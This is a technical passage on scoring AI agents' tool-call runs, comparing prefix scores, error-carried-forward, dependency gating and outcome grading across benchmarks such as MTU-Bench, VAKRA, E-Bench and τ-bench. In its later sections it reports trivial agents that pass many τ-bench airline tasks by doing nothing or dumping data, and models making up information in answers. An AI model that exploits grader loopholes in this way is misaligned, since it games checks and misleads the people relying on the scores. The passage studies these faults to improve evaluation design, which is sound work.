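Ma and colleagues use a similar tool-call ratio, but it covers several attempts at a task. They count the agent's calls in every attempt up to and including the first one with a correct answer. In their main experiment, they allowed up to three attempts. If an agent made five calls per attempt on the meeting task, the same number as the reference, and succeeded on the third attempt, its ratio would be 3.

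Another option is to penalize extra calls in the prefix score itself by changing its denominator. The next table gives the score for two runs under four denominators. In the first run, the agent makes all five reference calls correctly and adds a sixth. In the second, it makes the first call correctly and then stops.

| Denominator | Five correct calls and one extra | One correct call, then stops |
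|---|---|---|
| Length of the reference | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Length of the agent's run | 5/6 | 1/1 |
| The shorter of the two | 5/5 | 1/1 |
| The longer of the two | 5/6 | 1/5 |

Only the longer length penalizes both faults. The shorter length penalizes neither, and gives full marks to an agent that barely started.

Liu and colleagues define Tool-Exact-Match as the fraction of matching positions "up to the length of the shorter sequence". They may mean that the comparison stops at the end of the shorter list, in which case the denominator is still the reference length, as in the original benchmark. If they divide by the shorter length instead, this raises the scores of agents that stop early. The choice probably makes little difference to their results, because all three of their models made more calls than the reference on average, but it would make a large difference for a model such as LLaMA-4,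 which made only about 0.3 times as many calls as the reference in Feng and colleagues' tests.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MTU-Bench*, penalize extra calls more gently. Their tool number accuracy divides the tools that both lists share by the tools that appear in either, so run B gets 5/6. Their tool order accuracy takes the longest matching sequence as a share of the reference and multiplies it by

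$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{s}{n}\right),$$

where $s$ is the position in the agent's run at which the match begins and $n$ is the length of the run. Run B matches all five reference tools from its second call onwards, so it scores $\cos(\pi/6)$, or 0.87, instead of the 0 it gets from a strict prefix rule. An oddity of this formula is that no run can score 1. A perfect run of three calls gets 0.87 as well, and a perfect run of five gets 0.95.

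### First errors in a dialogue

MTU-Bench also scores whole dialogues, in which the user makes a series of requests. The unit here is a turn, consisting of the user's message and the assistant's response, including any tool calls. Wang and colleagues combine the judgments of each turn in four ways:

- The success rate is 1 if every turn is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The averaged turn success rate is the share of correct turns.
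- The soft averaged turn success rate gives less credit to correct turns that closely follow an error. A correct turn $j$ that comes after an error at turn $i$ gets $1-e^{-(j-i)}$, which is 0.63 for the next turn, 0.86 for the one after that and close to 1 from then on.
- The task process rate is the prefix score.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the weather in New York, a meeting at 10 AM tomorrow, an alarm for 9 AM, a reminder to call John and an email to Sarah. The assistant does everything correctly except that it sets the alarm for 9 PM. The success rate is 0 and the averaged rate is 0.8. The soft rate is

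$$\frac{1+1+0+0.632+0.865}{5}\approx 0.70,$$

and the task process rate is 2/5, or 0.4. The reminder and the email have nothing to do with the alarm, but the task process rate gives no credit for either.

The score under the soft rule also depends much less on where the error occurs. The table gives the scores for a five-turn dialogue with one error.

| Turn with the error | Averaged | Soft averaged | Task process rate |
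|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The soft rule can be read in two ways when there are several errors. Wang and colleagues define $i$ as the last incorrect turn and give full credit to correct turns before it. If the assistant fails on turns 1 and 5, $i$ is 5, so turns 2 to 4 get full credit and the score is 0.60. If $i$ is instead the most recent error before each turn, turns 2 to 4 are penalized for the error on turn 1, and the score is 0.49. The second reading better fits the rule's stated purpose, which is to reflect how an error affects later turns.

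The definition of the task process rate is also ambiguous. The main text of *MTU-Bench* describes it as the ratio of the first incorrect turn to the total number of turns, so a first error at turn $k$ of $n$ would earn $k/n$, but the worked example in the appendix uses $(k-1)/n$. The second version is better because it counts only the correct turns before the first error. Under the first version, an assistant that fails only on the last turn scores $n/n=1$, the same as one that makes no mistakes, and one that fails immediately still gets $1/n$.

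The published results show that Wang and colleagues used the version in which an error on the first turn earns no credit. On a set of difficult dialogues, the model ChatGLM3-6B had a task process rate of 0.00, which would be impossible if a first-turn error earned $1/n$.

The same results show how far a prefix score and a step average can diverge. GPT-3.5 and Qwen1.5-14B had almost the same averaged turn success rate, at 39.5% and 40.3%, but their task process rates were 1.8% and 12.4%. GPT-3.5 must have failed on the first turn of most dialogues, and nearly all the turns it got right came after an error. The averages alone would hide the difference between the models, and the task process rates alone would suggest that GPT-3.5 could do almost nothing.

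### What score to expect from a given step accuracy

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. Its expected step average is $p$, and its chance of getting all $m$ steps right is $p^m$.

For the prefix score, note that $L$, the number of steps before the first error, goes up by one for each $k$ such that the first $k$ steps are all correct. The probability of that is $p^k$, so the expected value of $L$ is the sum of these probabilities. Dividing by $m$ gives

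$$E[\text{prefix score}]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}p^k=\frac{p\,(1-p^m)}{m\,(1-p)}.$$

If an agent gets each step right with independent probability $p=0.9$, the expected number of credited steps in a five-step task is $0.9+0.81+0.729+0.656+0.590=3.69$. Dividing by five gives an expected prefix score of 0.74. The same agent has a lower expected score on longer tasks.

| Steps in the task | Step average | Prefix score | Steps before the first error | All-or-nothing |
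|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 8.6 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 9.0 | 0.002 |

On long tasks, the average number of steps before the first error approaches $p/(1-p)$, which is 9 for this agent. Making such tasks even longer only increases the score's denominator. Prefix scores from benchmarks with different task lengths are therefore not comparable, and a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks gives most of its credit for the short ones. The number of steps before the first error is a more stable measure, at least when tasks are long enough for the agent to fail.

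First-error rules also magnify differences between good agents. On a task with thirty steps, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.05 to the step average but raises the prefix score from 0.29 to 0.50. This can be useful when the step averages of the leading models are all close to 1. The same rules shrink differences between weak agents. Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 on the same task raises the prefix score only from 0.01 to 0.03.

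The MTU-Bench results allow a rough check of the independence assumption. If the difficult dialogues average about six turns, as the published percentages suggest, an agent with GPT-4's averaged rate of 55.8% should have a task process rate of about 20%. GPT-4's actual task process rate was 17.8%. The formula predicts 11% for both Qwen1.5-14B and GPT-3.5, but their actual rates were 12.4% and 1.8%, respectively. The assumption works well for GPT-4 and Qwen1.5-14B but fails badly for GPT-3.5, whose errors were concentrated at the start.

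Errors can also be concentrated in particular tasks. An agent might get every step right in 90% of tasks and every step wrong in the other 10%. Its step average, prefix score and all-or-nothing score would all be 0.9, whatever the length of the tasks. With five-step tasks, an agent with the same step average but independent errors would have a prefix score of 0.74 and an all-or-nothing score of 0.59. The prefix score therefore depends on how errors are distributed as well as on how many there are.

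### Why the first steps count most

If the steps differ in difficulty, with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the formula becomes

$$E[\text{prefix score}]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ \prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i.$$

The first step's probability appears in all $m$ terms of the sum, and the last step's in only one.

Suppose an agent faces a five-step task in which it always gets four steps right and gets the other right half the time. If the difficult step comes first, the agent scores either 1 or 0, so its expected prefix score is 0.5. If the difficult step comes last, the agent scores either 1 or 0.8, for an expected score of 0.9. Placing it second, third or fourth gives 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Wherever the difficult step falls, the expected step average is 0.9 and the expected all-or-nothing score is 0.5.

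A step's position sometimes reflects a real dependency. In the meeting task, `list_events` needs the contact identifier from `search_contacts`. But `find_free_slot` needs only a week, which the user has already given, so the benchmark's developers could have put it first. If they had, and the agent had followed that order and made the same mistake, run A's prefix score would have been 0 instead of 2/5, even though the agent would have been no worse at reading dates.

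Withholding credit after the first error makes a single prefix score hard to interpret. A low score may mean that the agent makes many mistakes, or that it has trouble with one tool used early in most reference trajectories. Searching for files and looking up identifiers are typical first steps, so a weakness there would lower the score on nearly every task, while an equally serious weakness in sending invitations, which happens later, would barely lower it.

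### Sequential models in test theory

Test theory, the statistics of exams and questionnaires, has long dealt with problems that people solve in steps. An example is an arithmetic question in which a student has to divide, then subtract, then take a square root. In *Sequential Item Response Models with an Ordered Response* (1990), the statistician Gerhard Tutz modelled such questions on the assumption that a student attempts each step only after passing the ones before it. The probability of passing step $r$, given that the student has reached it, is

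$$P(\text{pass step } r\mid \text{passed steps } 1,\dots,r-1)=F(\theta-\beta_r),$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability, $\beta_r$ is the difficulty of the step, and $F$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, usually the logistic function $F(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The student's score is the number of steps passed before the first failure. If $p_r=F(\theta-\beta_r)$, the expected score is the sum of products in the previous formula, before dividing by $m$.

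The model separates the student's ability from the difficulty and position of the steps, which a prefix score combines. A scorer can do something similar for agents without fitting a full model, by dividing the number of runs that passed each step by the number that reached it without an error. In the earlier example with one difficult step, this gives a pass rate of 50% for that step and 100% for the other four, wherever the difficult step comes.

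The scorer can also combine all the steps into a single rate. Suppose the agent with $p=0.9$ attempts 100 tasks of five steps each. On average, it makes 369 correct steps before any error, and 41 of the runs contain an error. Dividing 369 by 410, the total of those correct steps and the 41 first errors, gives 0.90, the agent's true step accuracy. Dividing by all 500 steps gives the prefix score of 0.74. The 0.90 rate doesn't depend on the length of the tasks, provided the steps are equally difficult and the errors independent.

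These pass rates can make later steps look easier than they are, because the runs that reach the fifth step without an error tend to come from easier tasks. Tutz's model accounts for this selection effect among students with the ability term $\theta$. For agents, a scorer would need a similar term for the difficulty of each task.

The analogy with exams stops holding after the first error. A student who can't do the division never gets to the subtraction, so the sequential model treats the later steps as unobserved, and they count neither for nor against the student. But an agent usually continues after an error. In run A, it made two more calls after choosing the wrong week, and the scorer has a complete record of both. Prefix scoring doesn't use that record, and because it divides by all five steps, both calls count as failures.

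## How much one error should cost the steps that follow

The argument for counting every step after the first error as a failure has three premises:

- Later steps use the results of earlier ones.
- A step that uses a wrong result is itself wrong, or at least of no use to the user.
- A step that looks correct after an error is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

These premises are most convincing when each step depends on the one before. Suppose that in run C of the meeting task, the agent searches for Diana instead of Dana. It then lists Diana's meetings, finds the right free slot in the week of 9 March, moves Diana's meeting there and sends her an invitation. Listing the meetings, moving one and sending the invitation all depend on the wrong contact, and the last two do damage. If the score should reflect what the user got, it makes little sense to reward the agent for competently moving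 the wrong person's meeting.

But `find_free_slot(9 March)` is on a separate branch, and the agent would have made the same call and got the same result if it had found Dana. The only reason to withhold credit from a later step was that it depended on the mistake, so there is no reason to withhold it from this one. A first-error rule withholds it anyway.

A consequential error, such as the `move_event` call in run A, is harder to judge. The call was useless to the user, but it showed that the agent could do this part of the job, since a competent assistant would have done the same with the slot the search returned. The next call, `send_invite(event_id)`, matches the reference exactly but sends Dana an invitation for the wrong week. Comparing parameters can't reveal this call's connection to the error, because the call depends on the error through the calendar.

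Whether later steps deserve credit therefore depends partly on whether the score should measure usefulness or ability. There are also two practical reasons to stop giving credit at the first error. First, the reference trajectory becomes a poor guide once the agent has left it. In run A, the agent searched the wrong week, so its best next call would have been a second search in the right week, which the reference doesn't contain. Second, many tasks end with routine calls, such as sending a confirmation, and an agent could get credit for these on every task without completing any of the tasks.

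### What models do after their own mistakes

The premise about ability is partly an empirical question. If mistakes in a model's history make it more likely to err again, scores on its late steps measure something different from scores on its early ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task in which even small models could do a single step. The model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

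The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, so the length of the history wasn't the problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

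However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use models that reason this way, so the result may not apply to them. But newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that ten frontier and open-weight models did worse as wrong answers accumulated in their context, even when the researchers had picked those answers at random. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail.

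In real agent runs, errors come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs, most of which have every step labelled correct or incorrect. The labels reflect what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible use of an earlier wrong result shouldn't count as a new error.

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
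|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how many wrong steps in a row one mistake begins. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, the streak averages $1/(1-0.404)$, or about 1.7, steps in software engineering and about 2.4 in computer use. A step average deducts credit for roughly that many steps. In a 28-step run, the average length for software engineering, a first-error rule deducts credit for 19 steps if the first error is at step 10.

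The clustering of errors doesn't prove that one mistake causes another. Errors concentrated in a few hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if no error affected the next. An early mistake can also damage the environment, for example by deleting a file the agent needs later.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the effect of the history from that of the environment. They saved the state of 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each state. They always started with the wrong value still in the grid, but the history they were shown varied. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

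| History shown to the model | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| With a note that contains no information | 51% |
| With a note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The informative note gave away one of the answers, which explains part of the gain from it. But the rewritten history contained the same answer, and the models did worse with it than with the unchanged history. A second experiment, with everyday apps, gave a similar result. When a database change hadn't taken effect, models completed 28% of tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after a message reporting failure. When the change had taken effect, they completed 49% after the success message and 38% after the failure message.

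How well an agent does after an error therefore depends on what the error did to the environment and on whether the agent can tell. The argument for withholding credit is right that this makes late steps a poor measure of basic skill, but that doesn't justify counting them as failures. If a bad history makes mistakes more likely, a wrong late step is weaker evidence of low ability than a wrong early step, and a correct late step is, if anything, more impressive. The evidence better supports leaving late steps out of an estimate of ability, as test theory's sequential models do, or reporting them separately. In the software runs, for instance, the agents got 97.0% of steps right after a correct step and 59.6% after a wrong one, and a single prefix score shows neither figure.

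A correct late step is even worse evidence that the task succeeded. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that was correct when judged on its own.

### Error carried forward

School examiners face the same problem when one part of a question uses the answer to another. Many mark schemes in mathematics and science handle it with "error carried forward" (ECF). Suppose part (a) asks for the speed of a 2 kg ball and part (b) for its kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$. The correct speed is 10 m/s, which gives 100 joules. A student who answers 20 m/s in part (a) and 400 joules in part (b) loses the marks for (a) but gets full marks for (b), because the student correctly applied the right method to the wrong speed.

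The running total that Sinha and colleagues used can be scored the same way. Their turn accuracy counts a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their task accuracy requires every turn so far to be correct. Task accuracy alone couldn't have revealed self-conditioning, because it doesn't reflect what happens after the first error.

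Carrying errors forward works well for this task because adding a number is about equally hard whatever the previous total. The difficulty of a tool call depends more on earlier results. A wrong search might return a single result, which leaves the agent nothing to choose between, or no result, which makes the next step impossible. Examiners have the same difficulty when a mistake makes the rest of a question easier, and they often limit the marks then. A scorer for agents would need similar exceptions and would also have to work out what the correct call was given the wrong result.

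Exams also serve a different purpose. They measure what a student can do, and nobody will act on the answer of 400 joules, whereas an agent changes real calendars. In run C, only the search for Diana is a fresh mistake, so the agent gets 4/5 with errors carried forward, even though it rescheduled a meeting with the wrong person. That score may be a fair measure of the agent's skill, but it would be a very poor guide to whether anyone should let it manage their calendar.

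### Starting each step from a correct history

A scorer can also prevent an error from affecting later steps by giving the model the reference history before every step, as T-Eval did in its test of tool choice.

In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models on ToolBench, which relies on live web services. These services often broke down, which made comparisons between models unfair. So in one of their two evaluations, they called no services and compared the model's output at each step with a recorded reference. Because no tools ran, the earlier results in the model's history must also have come from the recordings.

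On tools that also appeared in the training data for the researchers' models, ChatGPT matched the reference action in 58.7% of steps and GPT-4 in 55.5%. The references were checked recordings of ChatGPT's runs, which may have given it an advantage. A model that chose actions from a different but equally good route would have lost credit at every step where the routes differed.

This method's advantage is that every model faces the same situation at every step, so a weakness late in the task is as visible as an early one. If the agents in runs A and C made no other mistakes when given the correct history, both would score 4/5.

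The method can't show whether an agent notices its own mistakes, and the correct history may help the model by showing how somebody else approached the task. If the tools can change data, the scorer has to restore the environment as well as the history. Otherwise the model gets a correct history while the calendar still contains the wrong meeting time, much like the rewritten history that did harm in the planning-grid experiment. Pakhomov and colleagues show that this is feasible. They tested restored copies of 200 saved states from the planning task, and the copies always reached the same final state as the original run when given the same calls.

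### Withholding credit along dependencies

Another approach keeps the agent's real run but withholds credit only from steps that depend on an error. Let $D(i)$ be the set of steps that step $i$ depends on, directly or through other steps. With $c_i$ defined as before, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\prod_{j\in D(i)}c_j.$$

A step gets credit only if it and every step it depends on are correct. This formula gives the step average if no step depends on any other, and the prefix score if every step depends on all the steps before it. A first-error rule therefore treats every task as if each step depended on all the earlier ones.

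| Rule | Run A (wrong week) | Run C (wrong person) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit stops at the first error | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Credit stops along dependencies | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Step average, literal comparison | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Step average, error carried forward | 4/5 | 4/5 |

In run C, the dependency rule gives credit only for the search for a free slot. A literal step average gives the same score, because the wrong identifiers appear in the parameters of every call that depends on the wrong contact. The two rules differ on run A, where the invitation depends on the error only through the calendar. A graph built automatically by tracing parameters from call to call would miss this link and give run A 3/5 as well.

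In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trace failures to their source by representing the run as a graph in which each step points to the steps that use its output. Their software reaches each step only after all the steps it depends on, and a language model scores the step's output from 1 to 5. If the score is below a threshold, the software checks the steps that fed directly into this one. If any of them also failed, it labels the new failure as propagated from the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, it labels the step a root cause. These labels could support a score that withholds credit, though the paper doesn't define one.

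The language model judges plans against the user's request, but it judges later steps, such as tool choices, against the results they received. A step that makes sensible use of bad input should therefore pass, as it would with error carried forward. In run C, moving Diana's meeting would probably not count as a failure, which would leave the search for Diana as the only root cause.

The researchers tested this on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. In 150 runs, human experts had marked 195 steps as failures.

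| Method | Failed steps found | Root causes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 41% | – |
| Each step judged separately | 67% | 38% |
| Steps judged with the graph | 89% | 72% |

The last two methods used the same language model and the same criteria, so the improvement comes from the graph. Human experts agreed with each other on the root cause 81% of the time, which leaves little room to improve on 72%. The researchers also replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and scored the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 runs. Across all 450 test cases, 63% of the failed steps resulted from earlier failures, so a scorer that treats each failure as separate evidence of weakness will often count the same weakness more than once.

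The labelling rule is simple and can excuse a new mistake. Suppose that in run A the agent had received a slot on 17 March but moved the meeting to 18 March. The software would label this new error as propagated because the search before it had also failed. The method also needs a correct graph. About 12% of the runs contained loops or other structures that don't fit this type of graph, and root-cause accuracy on those fell to 58%. The runs were also short, averaging 3.8 to 6.1 steps depending on the workflow, and tracing dependencies through dozens of steps is presumably harder.

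### Letting the task's author decide

Instead of working out the dependencies from each run, a benchmark can let the person who writes the task specify which results are prerequisites for others. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, do this for calculations in particle physics. The author divides the grading into $K$ stages and designates some of them as gates. If an agent fails a gate, it gets no credit for any later stage. The total score is

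$$R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,c_k\prod_{\substack{q<k\\ q\in G}}S_q,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of stage $k$, $W$ is the sum of the weights, $c_k$ is the credit earned at that stage, from 0 to 1, $G$ is the set of gates, and $S_q$ is 1 if the agent passed gate $q$ and 0 otherwise. If every stage is a pass-or-fail gate and all have equal weight, $R$ is the prefix score. With no gates, it is a weighted average.

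The framework thus allows a first-error rule, but neither published set of experiments uses one. In both, the only gate is that the agent must submit valid answer files. In one task, the agent must find the decay rates of three particle interactions. A valid file is worth 0.04, and each of the three parts is worth 0.32 for an accurate number and a correct formula. An agent that gets the first part completely wrong and the other two right scores $0.04+2\times0.32=0.68$. If every check were a gate, it would score 0.04, even though the three calculations are independent.

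More surprisingly, the scoring also has no gates between the parts of a much longer task, whose six stages build on one another. The agent has to predict how many decays of a hypothetical particle a detector would record, starting from the particle's decay rates. Menzo and colleagues score the predicted number even if the reported decay rates are wrong. A prediction calculated from a wrong rate would probably lose credit anyway, because they compare the submitted number with the correct one. A gate would therefore mostly affect agents whose final numbers were accurate despite an error elsewhere in the file.

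Partial credit made some differences between agents clearer. On eight tasks involving decay formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed every check in 6 of 80 attempts with general coding tools and in 63 of 80 with specialized physics tools. Its average scores were 0.27 and 0.91. Without the physics tools, 74 of the 80 attempts were partly right, so the pass count alone would understate what the model could do.

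The main drawback is that the results depend on the author's judgment. On the detector task, GPT-5.6 had a higher overall score with the specialized tools than without them. But when the researchers counted only the two stages about the limits of the detector's sensitivity, it scored 0.81 with the tools and 0.84 without them. That reversal came from the weights, but a questionable gate could also cause one. The software keeps the result of every check, so anyone who disagrees with the author can calculate a different score without running the agents again. The grading covers only the submitted files, so it can't identify which call went wrong.

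### Gating whole stages

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) requires a run to pass each stage of the evaluation before it reaches the next, but is lenient within the first stage. The benchmark asks questions that agents answer by querying databases and searching documents, using more than 8,000 tools in 62 subject areas. The first stage reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether the combined results contain all the information in the reference results. A language model decides unclear cases. In the second stage, a language model checks that the final answer is correct and follows from the tool results. For questions with rules about which sources the agent may use, a third stage checks that it followed them.

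In the first stage, the agent can make calls in any order, including unnecessary or mistaken ones, as long as it ends up with the information it needs. Runs A and C would still fail, and so get no credit for the final answer, because the agent never got the right free slot in one and never found Dana in the other.

The table breaks the failures down further, showing the share of GPT-5.5's runs that passed each test and all the tests before it, for three types of tools. The first type has over a hundred tools per subject on average, and each answers a specific kind of question in one call. The other two types require several calls, using either 26 fairly specific tools or 9 general ones with more parameters to fill in.

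| Test | One-call tools | 26 specific tools | 9 general tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tools | 92.8% | 60.7% | 86.6% |
| Right parameter names | 92.6% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| Right parameter values | 81.8% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| Correct answer based on the results | 70.4% | 51.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.5 did about equally well with the specific tools and the general ones, but it made different errors. With the specific tools, it chose the wrong one in 39% of runs but then rarely made a mistake with the parameters. With the general tools, it usually chose correctly but lost 19 percentage points on parameter values. A developer would need to improve tool choice in the first case and parameter values in the second.

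The last row shows that good calls don't guarantee a good answer. With the one-call tools, about one in seven runs with the right parameter values still failed. In 62% of these failures, the model made up information that was in neither the question nor the tool's results. In the rest, it misread the results or cut them short.

Errors were more common when one call had to supply a value for the next. GPT-5.5 extracted the right value from the earlier result about 60% of the time, and no other model did better. On questions that required several linked calls, every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains got longer. The models did worst when the rules about sources made a question unanswerable. GPT-5.5 handled 4.9% of these questions correctly, and the best model handled 17.1%.

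Gating the final answer prevents an agent from getting credit for a lucky guess or for something it remembered from training. Naik and colleagues found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, tended to answer from memory when a question needed a single document search. Refusing credit for this is sensible when the questions are about a company's own data, since the model's memory may be out of date. But the benchmark then can't measure how well a model would have answered with the right results. The selection effect may also inflate the pass rates at later stages, making those stages look easier than they are.

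The first stage is also suited only to tools that read data. Suppose the agent in run C noticed its mistake after moving Diana's meeting, then made all five calls correctly for Dana. Its results would contain everything in the reference, so it would pass, even though Diana's meeting would still be at the wrong time.

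## When a different route is not an error

Run B did everything the user wanted, but a strict prefix rule gives it 0/5 because the agent listed the user's calendars first. The main objection to comparing an agent's calls with a reference is that many tasks have several correct solutions, and the reference contains only one.

Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but at each step it has a 10% chance of doing something harmless that differs from the reference. The scorer counts these differences as errors, so the agent's expected prefix score is the same as that of an agent with a 10% chance of making an error at each step. The formula gives 0.74 for a five-step task and 0.29 for a thirty-step task.

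In its January 2026 article on evaluating agents, Anthropic calls checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls "too rigid" because they penalize agents for being resourceful, and says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". The problem is worse with more capable models, which find more unexpected solutions. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the benchmark recorded a failure. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, and recommends looser checks based on the outcome.

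### Grading only the outcome

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou et al., 2026) applies this idea strictly. It has 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. After each run, the scorer compares the changes in the database with the required changes. They must match exactly, and there is no partial credit.

To create a task, the researchers gave a language model full access to a copy of the database. The model chose a set of changes, made them, and described them as a user's request, while the software recorded every changed row. Three models with the same access then attempted the task, and the researchers kept it only if at least two reproduced the changes. The agents being tested get only the request and the product's ordinary tools, so they have to find the relevant data themselves. The average task requires about 25 row changes.

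Each agent attempted every task three times. In a second version of the benchmark, agents could also write programs that called the tools.

| Model | Average success | Success in all three attempts | Average with code | All three with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 50.8% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
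| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 17.3% | 47.7% | 25.4% |

The 11 models averaged 54.6% without code. Even the best models failed at least once in three attempts on more than 40% of the tasks.

The second version is a good argument for grading outcomes. It lets a short program replace dozens of separate calls, and the average number of calls per task fell from 60 to 16. The same scorer worked for both versions without changes, whereas a reference trajectory written for the first would have been useless for the second.

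But exact matching still assumes there is only one correct end state. The tasks in *E-Bench* are worded to make this true. In one of them, the user asks for the earliest hour when four people are all free and the smallest room in the building that holds them, then dictates the description of a group chat word for word. Few real users are this precise. If the user had asked for any free hour that week, many end states of the database would have been correct.

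A grader that checks the outcome instead of the calls can therefore still reject a valid solution if it leads to an end state the grader doesn't accept. Claude Opus 4.5's loophole is probably an example. The task came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, whose airline section compares the final database with an expected one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends, in its checklist, that developers include every end state that a successful run could reach.

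*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how often τ²-bench's own scoring is wrong. Two people labelled 120 runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, chosen to represent a larger set of 2,160. Im estimates that the benchmark agreed with the human verdict on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 81.8% of runs, wrongly failed the agent in 11.2%, and wrongly passed it in 7.0%.

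The lack of partial credit also hides how close a run came to succeeding. In one *E-Bench* task, Tencent's model Hy3 had to tidy a player's friend list and mark one friend as a favourite. It made 46 calls and passed seven of eight checks. It first filled in the wrong field, which recorded that the friend had marked the player as a favourite. It later filled in the correct field but didn't clear the first one, so it scored 0, the same as an agent that makes no calls.

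### The agent that did nothing

On some benchmarks, an agent that makes no tool calls scores well above 0, because many tasks require no change and a final-state check passes an agent that leaves the data unchanged.

This happened on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a ticket change that the rules forbid, and the agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

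Repeating the tasks doesn't reveal the problem. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository for the same research, gives the trivial agent's score as 38% whether it has to succeed once in several attempts or every time. Because this agent never varies, requiring success every time makes it look better relative to real agents, whose scores fall. A second trivial agent, which dumped the contents of the database into its answers, scored 40%.

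Many real models have scored lower than an agent that does nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 language models on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, and GPT-5 scored 30% and GPT-4.1 16%. A lower score doesn't mean that these models were less useful, since they may have passed tasks that required real changes, but a total score can't show whether they did.

It would help to report tasks that call for a change separately from tasks that don't. Im sorts runs into four groups by whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one: correct actions, missed actions, correct refusals and changes that the agent shouldn't have made. An agent that does nothing would then score perfectly on the tasks that call for a refusal and zero on the rest. To deny it credit for those refusals too, the scorer needs evidence of work, such as a call that looks up the booking or a message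 that explains the rule to the customer.

Later repairs seem to have fixed many of the tasks but not the underlying loophole. The researchers who found it published a patch that lowers the trivial agent's score. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults in their grading or wording, and points to a cleaner set of the other 26. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *𝜏³-Bench* that it has also corrected wrong expected actions, fixed ambiguous tasks and tightened the criteria. However, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release still scores airline tasks by comparing the database and checking for required outputs. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any airline task that requires no database change and no particular output.

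*E-Bench* avoids this problem by discarding every task that leaves the database unchanged. As a result, it can't test whether an agent knows when to refuse.

### Accepting more than one route

A scorer can check the calls without requiring a single sequence. The simplest way is to write several reference trajectories and give each run its best score against any of them. With a second reference that begins with `list_calendars`, run B scores 6/6.

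This can require too many references. In the meeting task, `find_free_slot` can come first, second or third, so the five necessary calls have three valid orders. An extra `list_calendars` can go in any of six places in each order, which adds 18 trajectories. A task that begins with ten independent lookups has more than 3.6 million valid orders for the lookups alone.

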